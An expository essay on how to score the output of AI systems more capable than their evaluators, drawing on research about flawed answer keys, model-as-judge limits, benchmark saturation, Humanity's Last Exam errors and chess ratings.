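# Defining useful output for systems more intelligent than their evaluators

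## The argument that a judge must be as capable as what it judges

Many measures of intelligence are based on output. A person or machine responds to tasks, somebody scores the responses, and the total stands for how intelligent the test taker is. School examinations work this way, and so do benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare AI systems. But if a system does things its scorer cannot follow, its best work may earn no more credit than ordinary work, or may even lose marks. A closely related problem in AI research is scalable oversight, the supervision of systems that may outperform people at the task.

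One argument holds that the problem cannot be solved, because a judge must be as capable as what it judges. In this argument, an evaluator is the person, AI model, program, market or set of game rules that scores an output. Ground truth is the right verdict on an output, whether or not any evaluator knows it. The capability gap is how much better the system is than the evaluator at the task.

### Tasks, outputs and three kinds of verdict

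A measure needs tasks, outputs and a rule for scoring the outputs. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives these parts a notation. A task is a collection of instances. For example, "solve a maze" is a collection of mazes of different sizes and layouts. The response of a system π to an instance μ is a number, R(π, μ). The system's performance on that instance is the expected value of the response, ψ(π, μ) = E[R(π, μ)]. If R is 1 for a maze solved within the time limit and 0 otherwise, ψ is the success rate.

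In this notation R is a number, so the scoring has already happened. That is harmless with a maze, where the system either reaches the goal in time or does not. But with an essay or a course of medical treatment, somebody has to supply the rule that turns what the system did into a number. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, suggested thinking of a production function, which describes a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs. That proposal also needs such a rule, because it requires a unit in which to count the output.

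A scoring rule can measure whether an output is correct, better than another, or useful. Suppose a bus driver with high blood pressure asks for a medicine that will bring her reading below 140 and is safe to take with her current tablets. A prescription that does both is *correct* because it meets the stated conditions. If another doctor's prescription lowers the reading further, it is *better*, at least in lowering blood pressure. Whether either is *useful* depends on why she wanted treatment. She wanted to keep driving, so if the stronger medicine makes her dizzy at the wheel, it is less useful to her than the first.

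An evaluator's job depends on the verdict required. A blood pressure cuff and a list of drug interactions are enough to check whether a prescription is correct, but judging whether it is useful takes some knowledge of the patient's life and probably a few weeks. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* (2025), the engineer Chip Huyen warns against confusing different kinds of verdict. Huyen points out that people can often say which of two songs they prefer without being able to score either, but that a vote cannot settle whether phone radiation causes brain tumours.

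### The argument in five steps

The argument takes usefulness as its target.

1. A measure of intelligence by output has to score outputs, and more useful outputs should score higher.
2. How useful an output is depends on its consequences.
3. Foreseeing the consequences of a better plan takes the ability that the better planner has.
4. An evaluator without that ability will therefore misjudge plans that are better than any it could have made.
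5. So the measure has a ceiling near the evaluator's own level. Above the ceiling, stronger systems score no higher, and may score lower.

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines a system that finds cancer on scans where no human can see it. If human readers supplied the labels, those patients count as healthy, so detecting more of these cancers lowers the system's score. The patients later develop cancer that doctors can diagnose, which would show that the system was right, but someone has to go back and check. Treatment recommendations are harder to evaluate. If a system recommends a drug that doctors believe is wrong for the patient, but that is right for reasons they don't know, they will refuse to prescribe it, and the patient never has the recovery that would have shown the system was right. Manheim makes the same point about grandmasters grading the moves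 of chess programs that are now better than they are.

Few people would dispute that usefulness depends on consequences, but an evaluator can learn the consequences by waiting instead of foreseeing them. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a novel diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), which takes seconds to propose and years to test on a population. Waiting requires patience more than intelligence, but it only works if somebody has tried the plan, so it doesn't help with the drug that the doctors refused.

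When nobody can wait to see how a plan turns out, the argument depends on the claim that predicting a plan's results takes as much ability as making the plan. The usual support for this claim comes from chess. According to *Vinge's Principle*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who could predict every move of IBM's chess program Deep Blue could play as well as it does by making those moves. A reader objects in a comment under the article that a person could predict every move by working through the program's calculations on paper. This is true given an absurd amount of time, so the principle holds for predictors whose time is limited.

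The principle is also about prediction, whereas an evaluator sees the move and has to judge whether it is good. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the difference. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win, and they could be more confident of the result as it became stronger. The article compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the probabilities an onlooker would assign to Deep Blue's moves. A surprising move by RandomBlue should make its opponent expect to win sooner, while a surprising move by Deep Blue should make its opponent expect to do worse than before. An evaluator who cannot follow a move can therefore still learn something about it from the player's record, but the record justifies trust in the player and is not enough to score the move.

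David Dunning's chapter on the *Dunning Kruger Effect* makes a version of this claim about people. It describes a double burden, in which the gaps in knowledge that cause poor performers' mistakes also prevent them from recognising when other people choose more wisely. *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) tested the underlying assumption that assessing a performance draws on the same mental resources as the performance itself. Participants solved reasoning puzzles and judged their own answers. Poor performers had less information to judge with, but how well people used the information they had was unrelated to their skill, and the researchers reject the double-burden account. Because participants judged themselves rather than somebody better, the result applies only loosely to superior systems. Still, it suggests that a weak judge may lack information, which others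 can supply, more than judgement.

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike relies on that possibility in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding bugs in a large body of code, but if a second AI model points to a suspected bug, they can confirm it much more easily than they could have found it. Leike's general principle is that evaluation is easier than generation, which is close to the opposite of the argument above.

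### Perfect judgement, unlimited search and a lock

The best reason to side with the argument against Leike is that an evaluator with perfect judgement and unlimited time could produce the best output itself. There are finitely many possible outputs of a given length, so the evaluator could go through them all and keep the best, without any talent for invention. If a system makes something better than the evaluator could ever have reached, even with endless time, then the evaluator's judgement must be faulty somewhere.

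Choosing a single chess move by grading every option is almost practical. White has twenty legal moves at the start of a game, so a person who could grade all twenty correctly could play the best one. Grading moves and choosing them are nearly the same skill, so we shouldn't expect a weaker player to grade a stronger player's moves reliably.

The equivalence fails for longer outputs. A page of a thousand characters, written with thirty symbols, has about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible versions, too many for any evaluator to go through. But a person with no hope of finding a lock's combination can still tell with certainty whether a proposed one is right, by trying it. If the combination is forty binary digits long, there are 2⁴⁰ possibilities, about 1.1 trillion. Checking a proposed combination takes one try. If a wrong guess reveals only that it is wrong, finding the combination without help takes about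 550 billion tries on average, or a little over six days at a million tries a second. With eighty digits, checking still takes one try, while the search at that speed averages some 19 billion years.

For this lock, counting is enough to establish the gap between checking and finding. Whether such a gap exists for problems with structure that a clever method could exploit is a famous open question. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) traces it to a 1956 letter from the logician Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann. A machine could learn whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by checking all 2ⁿ strings of that length, but with n at 1,000 the universe would decay before it finished. Gödel asked whether a far faster search might exist. Computer scientists now call the general question P versus NP. P is, roughly, the class of problems that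 a computer can solve in a time bounded by some fixed power of the problem's size, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly. If the two classes were equal, any problem whose solutions could be checked efficiently could also be solved efficiently, as if anyone able to appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. Nearly all specialists assume that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

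The lock is also an easy case because the only question is whether an answer is correct, and one try settles it. Wei lists tasks ranging from those that are much easier to check than to do to those that are much harder to check. A sudoku takes long to solve and moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as calculating it. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay did. At the far end, anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will. Leike's principle therefore holds for only some tasks, and the bus driver's prescription shows that, even for a single output, it may hold for only some verdicts. Her doctor can check in a minute that the reading is below 140.

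### A strong claim and a weak claim

The lock example refutes the strong version of the argument, which claims that no evaluator weaker than a system can ever judge its outputs. Sudoku is another counterexample. If the strong version were true, the strongest model would have no eligible judge, as Huyen observes.

The weak form of the argument is that a less capable evaluator misjudges some outputs and cannot always tell which. An evaluator that knew which ones could exclude them and measure performance on the rest, but one that doesn't know is as confident in its wrong verdicts as in its right ones.

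Researchers have tested the weak claim quantitatively by having language models grade other language models. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had fifteen models solve problems with known answers and had each model grade the solutions of all fifteen without seeing those answers. In mathematics, the model Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a stronger solver than Llama. Strong solvers' mistakes are harder to catch because they carry an early mistake through consistently, whereas weak solvers tend to contradict themselves. Graders also rejected correct solutions, and did so more often as the problems got harder. In 39.1% of these wrongful rejections on hard problems, the grader had made a mistake in solving the problem itself. This is the mechanism the argument describes, in which an evaluator falls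 back on what it would have produced. Better solvers were better graders overall, but on hard mathematics problems the graders' accuracy levelled off at around 65%, where guessing gives 50%.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) used open-ended problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human annotators spent more than 500 hours marking the steps of solutions that leading models had written, and the researchers then asked other models to mark the same steps. The weaker graders passed nearly every step. Llama-3.3-70B's published scores, for example, imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 10% of the wrong ones.

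The same work also contains evidence for Leike's position. When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 marked their own solutions, each judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, and the researchers conclude that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the system it checks. But a grader that passed every step would be right exactly as often as the steps were, so only the excess over that share reflects any detection of errors. Each grader was also exactly as capable as the system it was marking. When Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest grader of the three, marked the work of the other two, it could not identify their errors.

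A ceiling can form when a grader passes nearly everything, because every strong system then gets nearly full marks. Burden notes that two test takers who both score 99% may differ in capability if the test cannot discriminate among high performers. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (2026), a report on a contest between AI agents that make teaching videos, describes such a case. The judge model separated the clearly weak entries from the others, but it scored all ten shortlisted systems close to the maximum of 5. Its ranking of the ten had almost no relation to a human crowd's (a correlation of −0.17, where 1 would be perfect agreement), and the two systems it ranked highest came eighth and tenth in the crowd's ranking. Repeated runs gave stable scores, so random noise in the judge does not explain the mismatch. The crowd's votes are not ground truth about good teaching either,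 so the correlation does not show which ranking was right.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) formalizes the ceiling in terms of what an evaluator can distinguish. An evaluator sorts what it sees into groups whose members it cannot tell apart, so it cannot certify any distinction within a group. Several evaluators together can make finer distinctions than any one of them. If one reader can spot false statements and another can spot bad arithmetic, together they can sort reports into four groups, while each alone could sort them into only two. The fifth step of the argument should therefore be corrected to place the ceiling near the level of all the evaluators combined, which may be well above that of the best individual. Capable evaluators can still be scarce. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that once models answer the easy majority of test questions correctly, only the hard questions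 that elite experts wrote still distinguish the models.

### Judging an output and specifying one

All these evaluators were judging an output that already existed. A specification states, before the output exists, what would count as useful. Huyen advises developers to write down their criteria before they build anything, a practice borrowed from programmers who write their tests first. For a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, one such test is that 15 and 20 should give 5. This test is easy to write and quick to run, but a program that returned 5 for every pair of numbers would also pass it.

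Specifying can be easier than judging. Deep Blue's programmers could specify that they wanted a won game without being able to assess the moves. But specifying can also be much harder. The bus driver asked for a reading below 140 and no clash with her other tablets. She did not mention dizziness because it had not occurred to her that a medicine might cause it, but after a week on the tablets she can say at once what is wrong. She only has to notice how this output went wrong to judge it, whereas a full specification would have required her to anticipate every way an output might go wrong. She would also have had to anticipate outputs that were better than she expected. If a system found a way to permanently remove the cause of her high blood pressure, it would only count as "correct" under her specification, the same as an ordinary tablet.

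The weak claim leaves open how often a weaker evaluator fails and whether some arrangement can make up for the capability gap. Seven cases test this, and each covers what the evaluator judged, how it succeeded or failed, and what a still stronger system would have scored. Answer keys store an expert's verdicts in advance, including the expert's errors. Chess ratings are based on results against opponents instead of a marker's judgement. Computer-checked proofs come closest to the lock, as do interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover. Lay people who must choose between experts have no such check, a difficulty Plato illustrated with doctors and quacks. In paid work, whoever pays gives the verdict. A thought experiment in which ants give instructions to humans isolates the problem of specification, and Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of intelligence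 needs no human judge.

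## Answer keys written by a weaker marker

An answer key is no more accurate than its writer. Where the key is wrong, a test taker who answers correctly loses a mark, as did the system that found cancers no human reader could see. How much this matters depends on which questions the key has wrong, and in the worst case it ranks the test takers in reverse order.

### How a better model gets a lower score

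Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions and its answer key is right on 80 of them. Models A and B both answer those 80 correctly, but A gets only 5 of the other 20 right, while B gets 15. B is the better model, with 95 right answers to A's 85.

Marked against the key, both models get 80 marks on the questions the key has right. The key is wrong on the other 20, and because each question has only two possible answers, a model gets a mark there exactly when it is wrong too. A is wrong on 15 of the 20 and gets 15 marks, while B is wrong on 5 and gets 5.

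| Test taker | Right answers | Score by the key |
|---|---|---|
| The writer of the key | 80 | 100 |
| Model A | 85 | 95 |
| Model B | 95 | 85 |
| A perfect model | 100 | 80 |

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this reversal is general. Under the conditions of the example, a model's score equals the key's accuracy plus the model's error rate, so the model loses a mark for each mistake it stops making. Scores peak when a model is as accurate as the key's writer, and fall as it improves further.

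The proof assumes that there are only two possible answers and that every model is right wherever the key is right. To support the second assumption, which sounds demanding, Dorner and colleagues cite earlier findings that, on real data, the more accurate of two classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) mostly gets right whatever the other gets right.

If the key's mistakes are unrelated to the models' mistakes, the models keep their order. Suppose the same key is wrong on a random fifth of the questions. A model with accuracy a then scores 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) on average, which gives A 71 and B 77. The gap shrinks from ten points to six, but B is still ahead. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with a simulated marker that gave the correct answer 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. The ranking of the models hardly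 changed. A marker that is often wrong at random can therefore distort the ranking less than a more accurate marker whose mistakes fall on the questions where better models outperform weaker ones.

Real language models make the harmful kind of mistake. When Llama-3-70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, supplied the answer key for grading the ten best models on a public leaderboard, their ranking changed a great deal but did not fully reverse. MMLU questions have four options, so a model can be wrong without matching the key's wrong answer, which makes a full reversal less likely.

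High agreement with experts, which developers often cite to defend using a model as a judge, does not guarantee accurate scores or rankings. If a judge's verdicts match the ground truth 85% of the time, its estimate of a model's score can still be 15 points too high or too low. In the worst case, it errs in opposite directions for two models, so it is certain to rank them correctly only if their true scores are more than 30 points apart. Leading models usually differ by a few points, and Dorner and colleagues calculate that a judge would need more than 99% agreement for every model it marks to guarantee the right order.

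### What a few true labels can repair

One remedy is to have an expert re-mark a sample. Suppose the judge marks model B on 10,000 questions and passes 85% of its answers. An expert works out the right verdicts, or true labels, for 200 of those questions. B was right on 190 of the 200, but the judge passed only 170. The judge's marks are therefore about ten percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate is 95%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The corrected estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average whatever mistakes the judge makes.

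However, the expert's 200 labels alone give an estimate of 95%. The judge's 10,000 marks help only if they make the estimate more precise, and here they make it less precise. The standard error (the typical size of the random error) is about 1.5 points for the expert's labels alone and about 3.1 points for the corrected estimate. The judge disagrees with the expert on a fifth of the questions, and 200 cases give a less precise estimate of the effect of those disagreements than of B's accuracy.

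The remedy is a weighted average of the two estimates, using the weight that makes the result most precise. Dorner and colleagues measure the benefit with a *sample efficiency factor*, τ, which is the variance (the square of the standard error) of the estimate from true labels alone, divided by the variance of the weighted average. If τ is 1.5, then 200 true labels plus the judge give as precise an estimate as 300 true labels without it.

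The best possible τ depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's marks and the true ones:

τ ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

No number of marks from the judge can push τ above this bound, and the paper proves that no other unbiased method can beat the weighted average when the expert labels a random sample. For models A and B, ρ² is about 0.009 and τ is at most about 1.01, so the judge's 10,000 marks are worth two extra expert labels. τ cannot exceed 1.125 for any model that, like A and B, is right wherever a better-than-chance judge is right.

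Their main theorem drops that assumption about where the mistakes fall. It bounds ρ² by one half and τ by 2 when the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are.

The 2 comes from the most favourable case. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. A judge no more accurate than the model makes at least 50 mistakes in marking them. The judge is most informative if it makes exactly 50 and they are all rejections of right answers, so that it also catches every wrong one. It then rejects 100 answers, half of them wrongly, and finding that share requires true labels. With these numbers τ is 1.9, and it approaches 2 as the model and the judge both approach perfect accuracy.

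The limit rises if the judge is better than the model. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, τ could be as high as 20. Such a judge may be realistic where checking an answer is far easier than producing it, as with the combination lock. The limit of 2 therefore mainly applies to tasks where the two are about equally hard. The limit also applies to human markers. If crowdworkers are less accurate than the model they are marking, their labels are much less useful than an expert's.

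In experiments, the gains were usually smaller than the theory allows. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for another's. The best possible τ was below 2, often well below, except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B. It was below 2 even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama-3-70B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' responses to the same prompts, GPT-4 replaced the experts in judging six models. τ came close to 2 for some of the six but never reached it. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts helped somewhat, although Llama-3.1-405B still yielded less than 2 when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

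All of this assumes that an expert can supply some true labels. The judge can at best halve the number needed, which saves meaningful time if each label takes a specialist an hour. But if nobody can establish any right answers, we have no true labels to correct the judge with.

### Certifying a model from its markers' disagreements

An older method avoids the need for true labels by addressing the easier question of whether a model is more accurate than the average person who helped write the key. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) does this by comparing an upper limit on the people's accuracy with a lower limit on the model's.

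The upper limit comes from how often the people agree. If two annotators (people who label test items) are each right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, then both are right on 81% of the items. They must therefore agree on at least 81%. Reading this backwards, two equally accurate annotators who agree on only 81% of items cannot each be right more than 90% of the time. For K annotators, where ℓᵢ is the label that annotator i gives, the average accuracy is at most

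U = √( (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ P(ℓᵢ = ℓⱼ) )

The sum includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which makes U a loose limit when there are few annotators. Xu and colleagues therefore also use a tighter approximation that leaves those terms out. Both versions assume that one annotator being right does not make another less likely to be right. If annotators tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often and U rises, so the limit becomes looser but still holds.

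The lower limit for the model is its score on the usual key, which combines the annotators' labels, for example by majority vote. This limit is valid if, on the items where the key is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. If the model's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

SNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs. For each of the 10,000 pairs in its test set, five annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Xu and colleagues estimated that the annotators' average accuracy was at most 90.4%, or 87.9% by a tighter approximation. A 2020 model called SemBERT matched the annotators' combined labels on 91.9% of the pairs. Using the tighter figure, Xu and colleagues were 99.99% confident that SemBERT beat the average annotator.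 On SST-2, which tests whether a text is positive or negative, another model scored 97.1% against a tighter limit of 93.9%. With only 1,821 test items, they were 62% confident that this model beat the average annotator.

In the 100-question test, the key is wrong on 20 questions. Model A repeats the key's mistake on 15 of them, so the condition fails, and the method gives a lower limit of 95%, ten points above A's true accuracy. Model B is right on 15 of the 20, so the condition holds, but its lower limit is only 85%. A perfect model would get a lower limit of 80%. The limit is valid for B and the perfect model, but it falls as the model improves, so the method may show that a model is more accurate than its annotators without usefully showing by how much.

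We can't tell from the agreement figures whether a model is like A or like B. A model trained on labels from the same kind of annotators may well have learned their mistakes, which would make it more like A. Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions by having annotators and models find the most common colour or shape in images, a task where a computer could determine the right answer. Both assumptions held there, but they still advise collecting a small number of true labels wherever possible.

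### Errors in an expert-written key

Keys written by experts should have fewer errors, but harder questions are also harder to check. A benchmark is *saturated* when several models score so near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. MMLU became saturated when leading models passed 90%. One of its intended successors, Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI organised it and, with the contributors, describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

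A question could enter the exam only if leading models failed it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions that the models failed went on to human review. This filter keeps the exam hard, but it also favours questions with wrong answers in the key. As an invented example, suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 30 of them with wrong keys, and models can answer 90% of questions correctly. Of the 970 sound questions, the filter removes 873 and leaves 97. But when a model correctly answers a question with a wrong key, the filter counts that as a failure, so nearly all 30 of those questions survive. The share of wrong keys rises from 3% to about 24%, and it rises further as the models in the filter get stronger.

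Human review was supposed to catch such errors, but the organisers did not expect reviewers to check every solution in full. FutureHouse, a non-profit lab that builds AI tools for science, later estimated that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers...*. The organisers report that experts disputed fewer answers, about 18% in a biology, chemistry and health subset and 15.4% across the public set. In the health-related subset, the figure would be 25% if one dissenting reviewer were enough to count an answer as disputed. The organisers defend the stricter standard because reviewers sometimes missed a fact that settled the matter, in one case from a decades-old paper. A disputed answer is therefore not always wrong, and some reviewers may have known less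 than the person who wrote the question.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the whole exam. Experts judged each question and answer, using several AI models' attempts as additional evidence, and accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs to the flawed ones, and other experts chose between the proposals or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. Some of these needed fixes only to the explanation, which doesn't affect scores. The experts could not settle the remaining 689 questions, more than a quarter of the exam. Among the questions that failed the first check, mathematics answers were often plainly wrong, while in physics, engineering and the humanities the experts mostly could not decide.

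One of the corrected questions concerns a method for speeding up language models, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked what share of the draft the larger model would accept if the two were the same model. The original answer was slightly less than all of it, because computer chips introduce small numerical differences. The corrected answer is all of it, because the question was about the method and not the hardware. An engineer could perhaps defend the original answer, so the revisers had to decide what the question meant as well as what the answer was.

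On text questions where the revisers had changed the question or the answer, the corrections raised GPT-5.2's score from 14% to 52%, moving it from third place to first, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 19% to 49%. On the full set, the seven models with published scores each gained roughly 8 to 12 points and kept the same order. Some of the gain may come from how the revisers worked. They used models' answers as evidence, so they were more likely to notice an error in the key when models disagreed with it than when models made the same mistake.

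The exam's format probably helps explain why these errors did not reverse the ranking. About three quarters of the questions ask for an exact answer rather than a choice of options. Two wrong answers to such a question seldom match, so a weaker model rarely gains marks by sharing the key's mistake. Better models still score higher, but only up to a limit. If the key were wrong on all of the disputed 15.4%, a flawless system would score about 85%, and a system could score higher only by reproducing the key's errors. The organisers call this limit the "noise ceiling" and plan to move researchers to a regularly updated version of the exam once models reach it.

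### Comparing models that all give the right answer

Two models that get full marks on a saturated benchmark may still differ in how they reach their answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study from LASR Labs and other institutes, tests whether a judge can use those differences to predict how models will do on harder questions.

The study recreated the problem from past data. It grouped models by the half-year of their release and treated each group in turn as new, with the seven or eight models from the previous half-year as references. A question counted as saturated if the three best reference models all answered it correctly. The study hid the other, harder questions from the judge, which was a language model. The judge saw only transcripts (records of a model's reasoning, messages and use of tools) in which a model had solved a saturated question,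 so it could not use the number of right answers to compare models.

For each question, the judge read two correct transcripts and chose the one it thought came from the more capable model. The researchers used comparisons between reference models, whose abilities they already knew, to determine how the judge's preferences related to differences in ability. They then used comparisons between new models and reference models to place each new model on the same scale. The method resembles chess ratings, except that a judge decides who won.

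The scale itself came from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from who answered what correctly. In the version used here, the probability that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and c is the chance of guessing right. If a is 1 and guessing is impossible, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One unit more ability raises that to 73%. A right answer to a hard question therefore counts as evidence of more ability than a right answer to an easy one, which a simple percentage ignores. The researchers estimated each new model's true ability from the hidden questions and compared it with the judge's prediction.

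Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the predictions had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the reference models. In units of ability, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to about 0.5. Asking the judge to score one transcript at a time worked much less well, with an error of 1.01, as did predicting from features such as length, with an error of 0.86. The comparisons were most reliable in coding and cybersecurity. In mathematics and science, their average error was also lower than the baseline's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

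This is evidence against a fixed ceiling. The judge's error did not detectably rise for new models further above the best reference model, whereas the other methods' errors grew. The comparisons also beat the baseline on six closed models in coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although the judge could not see their reasoning. However, the gap in this test is between the new models and the reference models, and the judge could be more capable than both. The result shows that a method can extrapolate beyond the models it was calibrated on, which is not quite the same as showing that a weak judge can assess a strong system.

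The method broke down in early 2025, when the new models first included reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics, the average squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models and 0.24 for the three other new models. The judge placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. On a question with a equal to 1 and no guessing, a model placed 3 units too low could be expected to succeed half the time when it actually succeeds 95% of the time. Hiding the reasoning from the judge only reduced the average squared error to 3.37.

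The contrast suggests that a new way of solving problems can mislead a judge more than higher ability does. Dorner and colleagues require fresh true labels for every new model because a judge's bias can change from one model to the next. The saturation study skips that step and assumes that the judge's preferences mean the same thing for newer models as they did for older ones. That assumption held for models that resembled their predecessors but failed for models that solved problems differently.

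Higher ability may still have contributed to the failure. By the study's estimates, the five reasoning models were 0.8 to 1.5 units better at mathematics than the best model of the previous half-year, while the largest such gap in the two main test periods was about 0.9. A new way of working cannot fully explain the failure, because the comparisons also failed to beat the baseline in three other periods in mathematics and science, including early 2026 in mathematics.

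The researchers could detect these failures because they had harder questions with known answers, including the Humanity's Last Exam questions that Zhai and colleagues had accepted without changes. A developer whose hardest test is already saturated has no such questions, so it could not tell whether the judge's error on a new model was closer to 0.24 or 6.20.

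## Contests: chess ratings and models that set each other questions

Chess programs passed the best human players years ago, but people can still find out which of two programs is stronger by having them play each other. The rules of chess determine who wins, so nobody needs to write harder questions or an answer key.

### Counting results instead of grading moves

Manheim asks how someone in 1970 might have measured chess programs such as Mac Hack VI, which won some tournaments but was no match for a grandmaster. Grandmasters could have graded each program's moves, and for decades their grades would have ranked the programs roughly correctly. By the late 1990s this method would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won games. A program that found a better move would have lost marks, just as a model does when its answer is better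 than the one in the answer key.

Playing against the programs would not have helped much either, because a grandmaster who keeps losing cannot necessarily tell whether the opponent is slightly or vastly stronger. Games between programs can show the difference. According to Manheim, they are how we know that programs stayed fairly close to the best humans for about a decade after Deep Blue and only later became far stronger.

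These games need no expert judge. The rules of chess fit on a postcard, as the computer scientist Regan notes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, and anyone who has learned them can recognise checkmate. The opponent does the part of the judging that takes skill. A strong opponent has an incentive to find and exploit any flaw in a move within the same game, so nobody has to foresee the move's consequences. The result is known within an afternoon, whereas the result of a novel diet takes years.

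A formula devised by the physicist Arpad Elo turns results into ratings. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The expected score, E, is ½ for players with equal ratings and just under 0.76 for a player with a 200-point lead. For an 800-point lead, the power of ten in the formula is 10⁻², or 0.01, so E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The best program leads the best human by roughly that much. Magnus Carlsen reached a record 2882 in 2014, and the online post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts the program Stockfish at 3700. With an 800-point lead, Stockfish would be expected to score 100 points over 101 games against Carlsen's one, which would almost certainly come from two draws.

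After a game, each player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a number the chess federation chooses. If K is 10 and Carlsen, with an expected score of 0.01, draws with Stockfish, he gains 10 × (0.5 − 0.01), or about 5 points. The more surprising the result, the more the ratings change.

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would not change its predictions. Elo therefore scores systems against each other instead of against a fixed standard, which lets the scale extend beyond human ability. Suppose one program outscores the best human by ten to one, which corresponds to a 400-point rating lead, and a newer program outscores the first program by the same margin. The newer program is then rated 800 points above the human, even if no human has assessed or played it.

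The steps cannot be too large. If a player wins every game, no finite rating gap fits the results, because the formula never gives an expected score of exactly 1. A system far stronger than every opponent would rank first, but we would not know by how much until it played something nearly as strong.

### What a rating leaves out

A rating doesn't show how far a player is from perfect play. Two careful adults draw every game of noughts and crosses, and a superintelligence would also draw against them, so all three would have the same rating. Every chess position is likewise won, drawn or lost under perfect play, and Regan reports a near-universal belief that the starting position is a draw. If so, a perfect player starting from that position could do no better than draw against an opponent who never made a losing mistake. Contests therefore have a ceiling too, set by the game instead of by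 a judge, and nobody knows how far above a rating of 3700 it is in chess.

We know what perfect play is for chess positions with few pieces. Programmers list every position in which one side is checkmated, then every position from which the other side can give mate in one move, then those in which the defender cannot avoid such a position, and continue working backwards. The resulting *tablebases* record the correct result for every position they cover. Regan describes a set that covers all positions of up to seven pieces and takes up 140 terabytes. A beginner can use it to check whether a champion's move has thrown away a win, which measures the move against perfect play without needing an opponent.

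But people can know that a verdict is correct without understanding it. One win in these tables takes 545 moves, and many others are so subtle that people doubt any human could carry them out. Experts can fail even with four pieces on the board. Players used to think that a king and rook defending against a king and queen had to stay close together, but the tables showed that the rook could often leave its king and hold out for up to 31 moves. In 1978 the programmer Ken Thompson, who had computed this endgame, challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win it with the queen within the 50 moves the rules allowed. Browne failed at the first attempt, studied the endgame at length, and captured the rook on move 50 of the second.

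Browne's improvement suggests that experts can learn something from verdicts they could not have reached. *A Database as a Second* recounts how another grandmaster, Jan Timman, used such verdicts at a tournament in 1992. When his game against Jonathan Speelman stopped overnight, Timman prepared using published computer analysis of the endgame that might arise, and he won.

The endgame against Browne also shows that one correct move can be better than another. Every move available to the defending side lost against perfect play, so a table listing only wins, draws and losses would have rated them all the same. The moves that delayed defeat longest were still better against Browne, because he could not find the win in time.

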